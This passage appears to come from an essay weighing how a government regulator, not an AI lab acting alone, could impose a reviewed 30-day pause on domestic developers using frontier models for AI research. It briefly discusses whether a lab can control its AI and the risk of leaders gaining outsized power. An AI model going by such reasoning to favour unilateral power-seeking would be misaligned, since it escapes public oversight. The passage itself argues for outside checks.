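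The last revision changes the plan most. Under it, the regulator checks that AI has reached the public trigger, then bars all domestic developers, including the lab, from using their newest models for AI research for 30 days. A judge reviews the order, which lapses unless an independent board renews it. The order can't bind foreign developers, so the lab gives up its plan to stop them and the government has to negotiate instead. But foreign governments then have less reason to attack the lab's data centres.

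If Congress has not created this power by March, the lab can still publish its results, brief more people and wait for the assessors, but its domestic rivals may carry on.

The original draft could turn out better if the lab can control its AI, its leaders deserve the power they would gain, a rival is about to cause a catastrophe, and every outside body is too slow to stop it. The executives would probably believe the first two conditions held even if they didn't. But they can help outside bodies act faster by supporting a law and rehearsing its use with the regulator before the model exists.
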